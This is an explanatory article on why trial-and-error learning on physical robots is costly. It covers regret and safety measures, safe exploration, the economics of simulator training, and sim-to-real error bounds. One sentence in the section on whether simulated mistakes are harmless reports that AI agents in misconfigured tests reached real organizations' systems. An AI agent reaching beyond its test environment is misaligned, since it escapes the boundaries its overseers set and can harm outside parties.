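# Limiting Costly Mistakes in Real-World Reinforcement Learning by Training in a Simulator First

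## Why are mistakes costly when a robot learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions by trying them and observing the reward that follows, without being told which actions are correct. When the agent learns by controlling a physical robot, its poor choices waste time and money, and sometimes they damage the robot or endanger people. A common response is to let the agent make most of its mistakes in a simulator, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, and then transfer what it learned to the real robot.

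In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learns to pick up a cube. The arm, a Franka Emika Panda, has to find the cube, grasp it and lift it to a goal position, guided by grayscale camera images. At every step, the agent receives an observation and outputs an action, which here means where to move the gripper and how far to open it. In the simplest scoring, a trial earns a reward of 1 if the cube ends up in the air and 0 if it does not. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward.

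The standard mathematical model of all this is the Markov decision process (MDP). Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function *r*, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given an action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected total:

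$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

If the arm's designers knew the transition probabilities, such as how far the cube is likely to slide when a finger brushes it, they could compute a good policy by planning. They usually don't, so the agent has to learn from data. In online learning, it collects new training data by acting in the environment as it learns. As and colleagues divide this process into episodes. In each episode, the arm runs its current policy for 250 control steps, a person returns the scene to a starting state, and the recorded steps go into a replay buffer, the store of past experience from which the algorithm trains.

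A simulator replaces the unknown transition probabilities with an engineer's approximation of them. It runs faster than real time, in many copies at once, and resets itself. The policy that the agent brings from the simulator to the real arm is its prior policy. The simulator behaves differently from the real system, and this difference is called the reality gap. According to As and colleagues, simulators often struggle with tasks that involve a lot of contact or depend on vision in complex scenes, so camera-guided grasping, which does both, is hard to simulate well.

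### Why the learner has to act badly at times

An action is suboptimal if its expected long-run reward is lower than that of the best action available in the same state. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives a short argument showing why no algorithm can avoid suboptimal actions altogether. The argument uses a bandit, an MDP with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a random reward each time.

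Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm succeeds 60% of the time when it grips the cube from above and 50% when it grips from the side. Every side grip is then a mistake. But in another world, which looks the same to a beginner, the side grip works 70% of the time. In that world, a learner that stops trying side grips after a finite number of attempts may have stopped because of an unlucky streak, and from then on it loses ten percentage points on every grasp. To keep its average loss shrinking in both worlds, it has to keep trying the side grip for as long as it runs, though less and less often. Taking actions to gain information, rather than because they currently look best, is called exploration.

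The training algorithms also need examples of failure. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of practical lessons from real-robot experiments, describes a grasping system called QT-Opt that learns to score candidate actions. To rank actions well, the scoring network has to be trained on both good and bad attempts, and the engineers aimed for roughly equal numbers of each. They began with a hand-written script that made 200,000 grasp attempts and succeeded on about 15 to 30% of them. The final policy succeeds 96% of the time, but its initial training data included roughly 140,000 to 170,000 failed grasps.

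A robot that starts with no prior knowledge has to make dangerous mistakes, such as going over the edge of a table, before it can learn to avoid them. *Leave no Trace* (2017) proposed a way for robots to learn to perform their own resets, but according to the paper, its algorithm cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until the robot has visited that state, or a similar one, and a person has had to intervene. Prior knowledge can reduce this problem, and a simulator is one source of it.

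### What a bad attempt costs on a physical machine

Most obviously, mistakes take time. A simulator can run a thousand copies of an arm at once, but a real arm produces only one second of data per second. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016) used between 6 and 14 robots to collect about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. About half of those were random motions, which succeeded only 10 to 30% of the time. (The method trained a network to predict grasp success, which is closely related to RL.) The robots failed on 47.5% of 30 grasps while emptying a bin when the network was trained on roughly the first eighth of the data, and on 17.5% when it was trained on all of it.

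In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) used a home-built arm that moves a cube from a table to a tray and back, and recorded the time, joint travel and human interventions for each attempt. In the first unattended session, five of eleven attempts failed, taking up 242 of the 434 seconds of policy execution. In three later sessions, the arm succeeded on 79% of attempts. Per success, this took 50 seconds of robot time, about 7,700 degrees of joint rotation and 2.3 seconds of a person's attention. The robot spent around a quarter of its time returning to the home position and waiting for the camera to judge the result, whether or not the attempt had worked. The study was very small, with one hobby arm and one cube, and the policies were trained beforehand on human demonstrations and stayed fixed. If anything, the figures understate the time and effort that trial and error takes,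 since a robot that is just starting to learn fails more than 21% of the time.

Trial and error also wears down the robot. Robots usually explore by adding random noise to their motor commands, and the 2021 review *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the resulting jerky motion may damage gearboxes and actuators. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers training a small four-legged robot had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors, until they found that keeping motor power low prevented the motor damage. Wear also makes learned behavior work less well, because a worn robot moves differently from the one that produced the data. In one grasping system described in the 2021 review, worn fingers lowered performance by 5% after as few as 800 grasps. In extreme cases, according to the review,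 a learned walking policy can stop working after a few weeks.

Mistakes also take up people's time. Someone has to watch for trouble, hit the stop button and put the cube back when the arm flings it out of reach. The 2021 review found that most robot-learning experiments up to then had one operator closely watching one robot. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "human bottleneck". The supervisor keeps training safe, but fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long and how widely training can run. In two of Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions, which used a different scheduling rule, each success took 10.4 seconds of human time, including 7.1 seconds dealing with cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach.

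The rarest mistakes do the most damage. A collision can break the robot's arm or whatever it hits, and a swing that sends a cube across the room could also hit a bystander's hand. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that safe exploration on real robots still requires human oversight and physical safeguards.

How serious a robot's mistakes are depends on the machine. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, built a robot for under $1,000 that works a video-game joystick, with bearings at every moving joint, and ran RL on it non-stop for weeks without a mechanical failure. *Physical AI* also reports that a system called SERL learned assembly and cable-routing tasks on real hardware in 25 to 50 minutes. So learning on a real robot isn't always ruinous, but a bad joystick move only loses points in a game, and SERL relies on automated rewards and reset policies that someone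 had to build first. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes another robot made for this kind of research, whose motors, gearboxes and structural parts must tolerate the wear from random exploration, a requirement that few factory or household robots meet.

### Four ways to count the cost

Researchers measure these losses in at least four ways, and a learner that looks good on one measure can look bad on another.

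Cumulative regret is the total reward lost during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Write ρ* for the expected reward of one trial under the best policy, and ρ with index *k* for the expected reward under the policy the learner uses in trial *k*. After *T* trials the regret, as Dann and colleagues define it, is

$$R(T)=\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(\rho^{\star}-\rho_{k}\big)$$

Sample complexity is the number of real-world interactions needed to find a policy of a stated quality. If the learner would hand over a policy with expected reward ρ̂ₙ after *n* trials, and the engineer will accept a shortfall of ε and a probability α of missing even that, then

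$$n(\varepsilon,\alpha)=\min\big\{n:\ \Pr\big(\rho^{\star}-\hat\rho_{n}\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\alpha\big\}$$

Dann and colleagues use a closely related measure, the number of trials in which the policy falls short by more than ε. Under a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, this number stays, with high probability, below a bound that grows only polynomially in 1/ε and the size of the problem.

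In a constrained MDP (CMDP) the designer adds a second signal, a cost *c*, which might be 1 whenever the gripper presses harder than it should. The agent maximises reward subject to a limit *d* on the expected total cost:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Taken literally, this restricts only the final policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, adds a requirement called safe exploration, which means that the agent should also respect its safety constraints during the initial learning period. For the cube-grasping arm, the limit then has to hold for every policy the arm runs while it learns.

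The fourth measure concerns harm that nobody can undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether the robot can still get home. Suppose the robot explores with a policy πₒ from a home state *s₀*, and its operator recalls it at a random time *T*, when it is in state *S_T*. They call πₒ δ-safe if some return policy πᵣ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ \delta$$

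The outer average, over β, covers every way the world might work, as far as the robot knows. The same return policy has to serve for all of them, which is harder than having some way back in each. Moldovan and Abbeel also show that a list of forbidden states is not enough to define safety. In one of their examples, two policies start with the same action, but one is safe at the 0.8 level and the other is certain to reach a dead end.

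An invented example shows how far these measures can disagree. Suppose the best policy grasps the cube in 90% of trials. One learner starts from scratch and succeeds 40% of the time for 50 trials and 80% for the next 50. It is expected to make 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 = 30 fewer successful grasps than the best policy. Another learner starts with a policy from a simulator and succeeds 70% of the time for 50 trials and 85% for the next 50. Its expected shortfall is 50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.05 = 12.5 grasps.

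Suppose the second learner drops the cube on trial 30 and the gripper jams against the bin and breaks as a result. The reward is 1 for a grasp and 0 for anything else, so trial 30 scores 0, the same as if the cube had slipped back harmlessly. Someone has to fit a new gripper before trial 31, but the regret is still 12.5.

| Over 100 trials | From scratch | With prior policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected grasps lost (regret) | 30 | 12.5 |
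| Trials before the policy reaches 80% | 50 | 50 |
| Trials before the policy reaches 85% | more than 100 | 50 |
| Grippers broken | 0 | 1 |
| Grasps lost, with a break priced at 40 grasps | 30 | 52.5 |

If the laboratory values a new gripper and a lost afternoon at 40 grasps, the second learner's total loss rises to 52.5 grasps and the ranking reverses. Without that adjustment, the regret does not include the break, because episodic regret assumes that each trial begins from a fresh starting state. The formula leaves out the spare part and the person who resets the robot. Had there been no spare, the arm would have stood idle for 70 trials, and a count that continued through them would have reached 30 × 0.2 + 70 × 0.9 = 69 lost grasps.

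Dann and colleagues use a medical example to point out that regret adds up shortfalls, so a few severe complications can produce the same regret as many minor side effects. The sample-complexity rows of the table don't show the break either, and with a target of 80% they don't show the difference between the two learners. A CMDP accounts for the break if the designer defined a cost for breakage, but an expected cost is an average. If each break has a cost of 1, a policy that breaks one gripper per hundred trials has an expected cost of 0.01 per trial, which is within a limit of 0.02. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list stricter constraints, which limit the probability of exceeding a threshold or the cost at every step.

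One way to compare different kinds of damage is to put them all on a single scale. Telrandhe and Sharma propose roughly this. They subtract a weighted sum of time, joint travel and interventions from each success, and whoever runs the robot chooses the weights. This seems workable for screws and spare grippers, but it is much less obvious how much weight to give an injury to a bystander's hand. That difficulty is the best reason to keep a separate limit on harm instead of including everything in the reward.

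### Low regret now, a worse policy later

Even when nothing breaks, a learner can have high regret during training and still end with a good policy, or the reverse. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two kinds of trial. When treatments for a severe disease are tested, wrong choices harm the patients in the trial, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics firm testing face creams cares only about the cream it finally sells, so the right measure is simple regret, the gap between the best option and the one the learner recommends when testing ends.

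Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret must be in the worst case. A later survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), gives the relation as *r* ≥ exp(−*CR*), where *r* is the simple regret, *R* the cumulative regret (in expectation) and *C* a constant. Intuitively, a learner that avoids losses rarely tries the options that look inferior, so it stays unsure whether they really are. The result concerns long runs. For small or moderate numbers of trials, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies built for low cumulative regret can recommend better options than strategies that explore evenly.

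The conflict gets worse when the task changes between learning and use. *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting* (Xu, Zhang and Murphy, 2024) studies a learner that works on one task for *T* steps and then has to propose a fixed policy for a second task, using only the data from the first. One algorithm can achieve the best possible growth rates for both cumulative regret in the first task and simple regret in the second if the two tasks are the same, but not if the reward or the information the policy may use changes between them.

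One of their constructions is easy to apply to the arm. In the first task, the arm only has to lift the cube, and a grip from above works 50% of the time, against 40% for a grip from the side. The second task is stacking. The top grip succeeds at that 50% of the time too, but the side grip's success rate is unknown and could be either 40% or 60%. Only side grips can show which it is, and each one loses a tenth of a lift on average. Telling 40% from 60% takes on the order of a hundred side grips, or about ten lost lifts. A learner that keeps regret low in the first task stops making side grips long before that, so it has to guess which grip is better for stacking.

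The general bound follows the same arithmetic. With *N* side grips the learner can detect differences of about 1/√*N*, while its cumulative regret (CR) grows in proportion to *N*. The simple regret (SR) it risks in the second task therefore shrinks only with the square root of what it was willing to lose in the first:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SR}]\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CR}]}\ \ge\ \text{a positive constant, in the worst case}$$

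An algorithm with the usual optimal regret, which grows like √*T*, then can't get its simple regret below order *T*^(−1/4), while pure exploration would have reached *T*^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, the shortfall after 10,000 trials is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Xu and colleagues recommend mixing extra random actions into the first task, or only exploring during it if the second task will run much longer.

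The setting is a bandit problem with examples from mobile health, where no action can destroy anything, so the numbers don't carry over to robots. The mechanism probably does, since laboratories constantly change objects, grippers and goals. This is a problem because the extra exploration needed for a later task wears out the robot's arm. A simulator would let the robot explore freely, provided that simulated exploration really doesn't count against the robot's working life, which is complicated to account for.

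### How safe exploration became a research problem

A good number of papers on safe exploration already existed when Moldovan and Abbeel studied it in 2012. Some judged an action's safety by the robot's best estimate of what would happen next and ignored the uncertainty in that estimate, which Moldovan and Abbeel showed was not enough to guarantee safety. Their main criticism was that the guarantees in the theory of efficient exploration assume an ergodic environment, meaning that from any state some policy leads to any other, or informally that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (For Markov chains, which involve no choice of action, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a stricter definition that also rules out getting trapped in a cycle.) A helicopter can't recover from a crash, and most physical systems would break before an algorithm of this kind had explored much,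 yet papers tended to present the assumption as a harmless technicality.

They based a better approach on how a novice pilot learns, lifting a model helicopter barely off the ground, setting it down, and going higher only with practice. Determining whether a δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check, although it allows less exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extended the idea with an algorithm that starts from a small set of states known to be safe and expands it, going only where it can also get back.

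In June 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley brought the problem of harmful mistakes during learning to a wider audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed it as one of five practical research problems. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. OpenAI's announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), used the example of whether an agent can learn to find its way around without ever falling off a ledge.

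The paper noted that common exploration methods either act at random or treat the unknown as promising, so they make no attempt to avoid danger. Methods that follow one exploratory plan for longer could do even more harm. Engineers can often prevent accidents with hard-coded rules, such as making a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. These rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is hardly true of an agent that runs a power grid. The paper listed "simulated exploration" among six broad lines of research, because exploring in a simulator leaves less opportunity for catastrophe in the real world. An agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in reality. The paper said some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since simulators can't perfectly capture many complex situations.

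## When is simulator training a sunk cost?

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and can't recover, so it shouldn't influence later decisions. On the day a robot arm trained in a simulator starts real work, the cost of its simulated training is sunk, and only the real arm's mistakes can add to the total. But that cost was still avoidable before anyone wrote the simulator, and a month after the arm starts work, the engineers may have to spend more to correct the simulator and train again.

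### Which costs are still open when the robot starts work

The total cost of a robot that learns first in a simulator has four parts:

$$C = C_{\text{build}} + C_{\text{sim}} + C_{\text{real}} + C_{\text{damage}}$$

The first term is the cost of writing the simulator and calibrating it, which means adjusting it until the simulated arm moves like the real one. *C*_sim is the cost of computing time for simulated training. *C*_real is the cost of practice on the real arm, including the operator's wages and ordinary wear, and *C*_damage is the cost of any damage or injury the arm causes.

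When the trained policy first runs on the real arm, *C*_build and *C*_sim are sunk, apart from anything the laboratory could resell, such as its graphics processors (GPUs). The laboratory can still limit *C*_real and *C*_damage, although it has usually already used some real robot time to calibrate the simulator. *Physical AI* lists three uses for scarce real-world data: training policies, calibrating simulators and validating the results. By the first real run, the calibration is over, but much of the validation is still to come.

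Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cube-grasping arm needs 200 hours of practice to learn its task without a simulator, and an hour of robot time costs $100. Learning then costs $20,000. If a simulator costs $12,000 to build, calibrate and run, and cuts robot practice to 20 hours, the total falls to $14,000 and the simulator is worth building.

More generally, it pays to build the simulator if

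$$C_{\text{build}}+C_{\text{sim}} \;<\; w\,(H_0-H_1)+(D_0-D_1)$$

where *w* is the price of a robot hour, *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the hours of real practice without and with the simulator, and *D*₀ and *D*₁ are the expected damage in each case. Leaving damage aside, the right-hand side is $100 × 180 = $18,000. A $12,000 simulator would break even if it cut the practice only to 80 hours, or if a robot hour cost about $67. It might also fail completely and leave the laboratory with all 200 hours still to do. If the chance of that is above one in three, the expected saving is less than $12,000 and the laboratory shouldn't build it.

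Now suppose the simulator exists and the $12,000 is gone. The remaining 20 hours of fine-tuning, meaning further training on the real arm, will cost $2,000. A supplier then offers a ready-made grasping program that achieves the same result for $1,500. The laboratory should buy it and save $500, and this would be just as true if the simulator had cost $1,000 or $100,000. Buying the program may feel like wasting the simulator, but fine-tuning would not bring the $12,000 back. (Had the offer come before the project started, the laboratory should have taken it and never built the simulator.)

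The risk of damage can reverse the choice, because damage can still be avoided. If the purchased program has a 20% chance of breaking a $3,000 gripper and fine-tuning has a 2% chance, the expected costs become $2,100 for the purchased program and $2,060 for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning is slightly cheaper.

### Cheap, harmless and irrelevant

People who call simulator training free may have any of three claims in mind, and each can be true when the others are false.

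Simulated samples are called cheap because each additional step costs little when the simulator runs much faster than the real robot on affordable computers. That price excludes the cost of building the simulator, so a laboratory can have very cheap samples and still lose money on the project.

Simulated mistakes are harmless only while the simulator is isolated from real systems, so that nothing the agent does inside it can reach a motor, a network or a person. In 2026, AI agents in misconfigured tests reached the systems of real organizations. With proper isolation, a simulated crash breaks nothing and adds nothing to the real robot's cumulative regret. But the agent may still not learn the right lesson from it, and the harm then comes later, when the real robot acts on what the agent learned in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators* (Cutler, Walsh and How,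 2014) describes a remote-controlled car whose best settings in simulation produce tight turns that make the real car spin out.

Simulator spending that can't be recovered is irrelevant to the next decision, whether the samples were cheap or expensive, but the next hour of simulator work is a new cost. The simulator can still be valuable, since the trained policy may be the best starting point available. A laboratory planning a second simulator should still consider what the first one cost.

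### What simulated training costs now

According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, a 2025 chapter on two-legged robots, learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on hardware. An estimate of months looks high for a controller that acts 50 times a second, since it would complete 50 million steps in under two weeks of uninterrupted motion. However, falls, resets and repairs would add considerably to that time.

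In simulation the same kind of training can take minutes. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid robots to walk over rough ground while being pushed, using thousands of simulated copies on a single consumer GPU, an RTX 4090. They also ran simulator-trained policies on two real humanoids. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, cut training on a similar walking task to 0.77 minutes with four H100 data-center GPUs. That figure leaves out start-up and compilation, which take 20 to 40 seconds if the computer has stored the compiled programs and up to about three minutes if it hasn't. Bohlinger and Peters have so far tested their policies only in simulation, so it isn't yet clear how well policies trained this quickly would work on a real robot.

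Some tasks need far more simulator training than walking. A typical training run in *OmniContact* (2026), which teaches a humanoid to carry boxes and push suitcases, takes about 36 hours on four RTX 4090s, or about 144 GPU-hours. Seo and colleagues' walking policy took a quarter of a GPU-hour.

Training a robot to work from camera images takes much more computing power. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a humanoid to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another, guided by its own camera. The team first used 16 GPUs to train a "teacher" policy that received the exact positions of everything in the scene. They then used 64 GPUs to train a "student" policy to imitate the teacher from simulated camera images. Simulating images at scale is typically at least ten times slower than simulating the physics alone, and the team found that training with little computing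 power often failed. The finished policy succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials on the real robot. A human operator with more than 1,000 hours of practice controlling the same model of robot succeeded every time, but was slightly slower.

Without parallel computing, a simulator's speed advantage over real time may be small. In the benchmark *BiGym 2.0* (2026), one simulated humanoid in a household scene runs 7 to 11 times faster than real time without cameras, and only 4 to 6 times faster with three small ones. A laboratory with one computer and a camera-guided task may therefore collect simulated samples faster than real ones but still spend considerable time doing so.

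### The engineers' time

Labor often costs more than computing time, though computing time is easy to measure. In *TDC* (2026), a system for contact-heavy tasks, setting up the simulation took about one person-hour per task, and writing the program that generated demonstrations in it took another five.

Software has made the first of these jobs faster. *PolaRiS* (2025) turns a real scene into a simulated one with typically less than 20 minutes of human effort, although its scenes are for testing policies, not training them. *RoboSnap* (2026) automates the whole process from a single photograph, averaging 21.4 minutes of computing per scene over 564 scenes. *AutoRSR* (2026) points out that even with a simulated scene, somebody usually still has to align it with the robot and produce the first demonstrations, by steering a real robot or specifying the motions by hand.

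To train Xue and colleagues' humanoid, people collected 200 of those demonstrations inside the simulator. Training episodes started from moments sampled from these recordings, so the teacher could practice the late stages of the task before it had mastered the early ones. The teacher's success rate reached nearly 95% with the demonstrations but stayed below 10% without them, even in the same simulator.

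Software can also generate many simulated demonstrations from a few real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20 to 50 demonstrations on a real arm for each of four tabletop tasks, then used a program to generate 1,000 simulated ones per task from them. They tested two large pretrained policies that take camera images and written instructions. With simulated practice added, the better policy succeeded in 66% of real trials on average, up from 27% with real demonstrations alone. They evaluated only one trained policy per condition, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

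### Simulator bills that come back

The sunk-cost argument is weakest when the first policy performs poorly. Seo and colleagues say engineers usually train a policy, run it on the robot, find errors in the simulator, correct them and train again, repeating this until the policy is reliable. Each round adds new spending to *C*_build and *C*_sim after the robot has started work. This cycle is why they are interested in 15-minute training. Ten rounds would take 15 days with 36-hour runs, but two and a half hours with 15-minute runs.

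Calibration can also become outdated. The camera's position on the humanoid that Xue and colleagues used differs between units and can drift over time on the same robot. They therefore matched simulated images to real ones and varied the camera's position during training so that small shifts would do less harm. For the fingers, they replayed the same grasping motion on the real hand and in simulation, then adjusted the simulated joints until the two motions matched. Wear on the real hand could eventually make them differ again.

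The alternative to another round in the simulator is to finish training on the real robot. As and colleagues found that their simulator-trained arm could find the cube but often failed to lift it. Roughly ten minutes of training on the real arm, including resets and data transfer, raised its success rate to almost 100%. At the invented rate of $100 an hour, that is about $17, far less than most corrections to a simulator would cost. People still had to reset the scene and keep the training safe. As and colleagues also did more than 100 training runs on three real robots to learn which settings make this fine-tuning stable, but the cost of those runs is already sunk for anyone who reads their results.

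### Choosing where to take the next sample

Cutler and colleagues let the agent choose, throughout learning, between several simulators and the real system, whereas engineers usually stop using the simulator after an initial stage. Their method, multi-fidelity reinforcement learning, orders these from the crudest simulator, which uses the fewest resources per step, to the real robot. It doesn't require exact figures for resource use, but it assumes that a step at any level uses many times the resources of a step at the level below.

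It also assumes that the simulators are optimistic. A simulator may overrate an action, but it may underrate one by no more than a known margin β. In the simplest version, the bandit from the previous section, the agent keeps an upper bound *U* on the reward that each action *a* could bring at each level *d*:

$$U_d(a)=\min\big(\hat U_d(a),\; U_{d-1}(a)+\beta_{d-1}\big)$$

Here Û is the bound from the agent's own experience at that level, and the other term is the bound inherited from the simulator below. The agent always picks the action with the highest bound. Once it has settled on a best action at one level, it tests that action at the next level up. If it learns something new there, and the action that now looks best hasn't had enough trials in the simulator below, the agent goes back down with its new measurements, so that simulator no longer repeats a mistake found in the real system.

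Cutler and colleagues tested this with five actions, two simulators and a top level that stood in for the real system. Each action needed 20 samples. In one test, the two actions that looked best in the better simulator were mediocre at the top level. The sample counts below are theirs, and the costs assume invented prices of 1 cent, 10 cents and $10 per sample.

| Method | Crude simulator | Better simulator | Top level | Total cost |
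|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 0 | 0 | 100 | $1,000 |
| Moving up only | 100 | 60 | 80 | $807 |
| Moving up and down | 100 | 80 | 60 | $609 |

The last two rows differ by a single action. The agent that could only move up tested it at the top for $200, while the other agent went back and tested it in the better simulator for $2.

The agent chose speeds and turning radii to drive a real remote-controlled car around a track quickly. When it chose them once per three-lap run, it needed fewer than half as many real samples as a method that only moved up the chain. When it chose them again for every segment of the track, it needed 35% fewer. Both methods ended with laps of about 3.7 seconds. Cutler and colleagues averaged only three learning runs per method. However, they also proved that, with high probability, any action the bandit agent tries in the real world is either nearly the best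 one or one that could be found to be bad only by trying it there.

In terms of the cost equation, this agent ignores sunk costs. It considers only what the next sample from a simulator could teach it and what that sample would cost, not how many it has already taken. Since the agent may return to the simulator at any time, *C*_sim can keep growing after real-world training begins. Jiang proved in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* that using the simulator only once is sometimes not enough, so going back can be essential. Di Castro Shashua, Di Castro and Mannor (2021) take a related approach in *Sim and Real*, where the agent learns from the simulator and the real world at the same time and keeps a separate replay buffer for each.

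The weak point is the assumption that the simulator is optimistic. Cutler and colleagues consider such optimism fairly common, because crude simulators tend to model every maneuver as working perfectly. But if a simulator wrongly shows the arm's side grip failing every time, the agent may never try that grip on the real cube.

### When the real robot learns faster

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Trade-off on Sim2Real Learning* that some robots should skip simulated training. Their wheeled robot, built for a combat game, had to move around a 5-by-8-meter arena until it could see plastic boxes standing in for enemies. They compared two algorithms, deep Q-learning and Deep PILCO. Deep Q-learning learns the value of each move directly from experience and needs a lot of experience to do so. Deep PILCO uses experience to build a predictive model of the robot's surroundings, estimates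 how uncertain each prediction is, and works out a policy from the model. It needs few trials but more computing for each.

With one enemy, Deep PILCO found a solution on the real robot within 11 episodes, or about half an hour at 160 seconds per episode. Deep Q-learning took around 90 episodes, or more than two and a half hours at 103 seconds per episode. With two enemies, Deep PILCO took less than an hour, while deep Q-learning had not found a stable solution after 400 episodes. Even in simulation, deep Q-learning took several times longer than Deep PILCO did on the real robot.

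This comparison changes both the algorithm and the setting. Deep PILCO was slightly faster in the simulator than in the real world, so most of the advantage came from the algorithm. The simulator ran at only 2.4 times real speed. Each real Deep PILCO episode consisted of about 100 seconds of driving and 60 of computing, and a simulator can shorten only the driving, so a simulated episode would still take about 102 seconds. Huang and colleagues also tuned both algorithms in simulation beforehand to save the expense of running real robots, so even their real-world learning required simulator time.

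Their argument still holds for tasks that a robot can learn in an hour without breaking anything. At $100 an hour, a $12,000 simulator could not pay for itself on one such task. The same goes for the assembly tasks that SERL learned on real hardware in under an hour. Huang and colleagues' robot could learn this way because a bad move led only to a poor view of a plastic box. If an arm might break a $3,000 gripper on its first afternoon, preventing that damage may matter more than saving hours.

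## How much real-world trial and error can a simulator save in theory?

A laboratory has to decide whether to build a simulator before it knows how much real-world practice the simulator will save. Theorists have tried to bound these savings in advance. The savings depend on how far the simulated transition probabilities are from the real ones, where the errors lie, and what the robot carries over from the simulator to the real world.

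### How errors add up over a trial

The oldest result, the simulation lemma, is about a robot that runs the simulator's best policy and learns nothing more. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, state it for a simulator and a real system that share everything except their transition probabilities. A trial lasts *H* steps, and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. They measure the error for a given state and action by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to the same event. If the simulated cube slips 10% of the time after some grip, the real one slips 12% of the time, and nothing else differs, the error is 0.02. If no error anywhere exceeds *e*, then

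$$V^{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{sim}})\ \ge\ V^{\text{real}}(\pi^{\star})-2H^2e$$

where *V* is the expected total reward in the real system, π_sim the best policy in the simulator and π* the best policy in reality.

To see where the *H*² comes from, suppose the same policy runs in the simulator and on the real arm side by side. At each step, the two trials diverge with probability at most *e*. With *e* = 0.001 and 50 steps, at most 50 × 0.001 = 5% of trials diverge. The real arm may then miss every reward that the simulated arm still collects, which is at most 50 points. The policy's expected totals in the two systems therefore differ by at most 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points, or *He* × *H*. The simulator may overestimate the total for its own best policy by that much and underestimate the total for the real arm's best policy by as much, which doubles the bound. Using the simulator's best policy therefore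 loses at most 5 of the 50 points on average.

This overstates the loss a little, because a trial that goes wrong near the end has few rewards left to lose. Counting only the remaining rewards would roughly halve the bound, but it would still grow with the square of *H*. When a task gives a single point for success, the same proof limits the loss to at most 2*He*. The cube-grasping arm's trials last 250 steps, so an error of 0.001 could lower its success rate by up to 50 percentage points. At an error of 0.002, the limit reaches 100 percentage points, so the lemma no longer provides any guarantee.

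Total variation can also exaggerate how much a simulator's errors matter in physical systems. If a deterministic simulator puts the cube one millimeter from where the real cube always stops, the two outcomes never coincide, so the error is 1, the largest possible, even if the arm could grasp the cube equally well in either place. The lemma gives a worst-case guarantee, so a policy can transfer well even when the lemma doesn't guarantee that it will.

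### One mistake can make a simulator useless

Because *e* is the largest error anywhere, a simulator that is perfect except for one completely wrong transition also has *e* = 1. Jiang proved that such a simulator may save none of the real-world learning.

Jiang's example is a grid in which an agent has to reach a star on the far side of a row of obstacles. The row has a single gate, and the agent doesn't know where it is. An episode ends when the agent hits an obstacle or reaches the star. Suppose the simulator leaves out the gate. It is wrong about only one state-action pair, the step through the gate, but the agent still has to try one place after another, as it would without a simulator. If the gate could be in any of 100 places, the agent hits an obstacle about 50 times on average before finding it. In general, he showed that the number of real trials can grow with the number of states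 even when the simulator has a single error, because the agent doesn't know where the error is.

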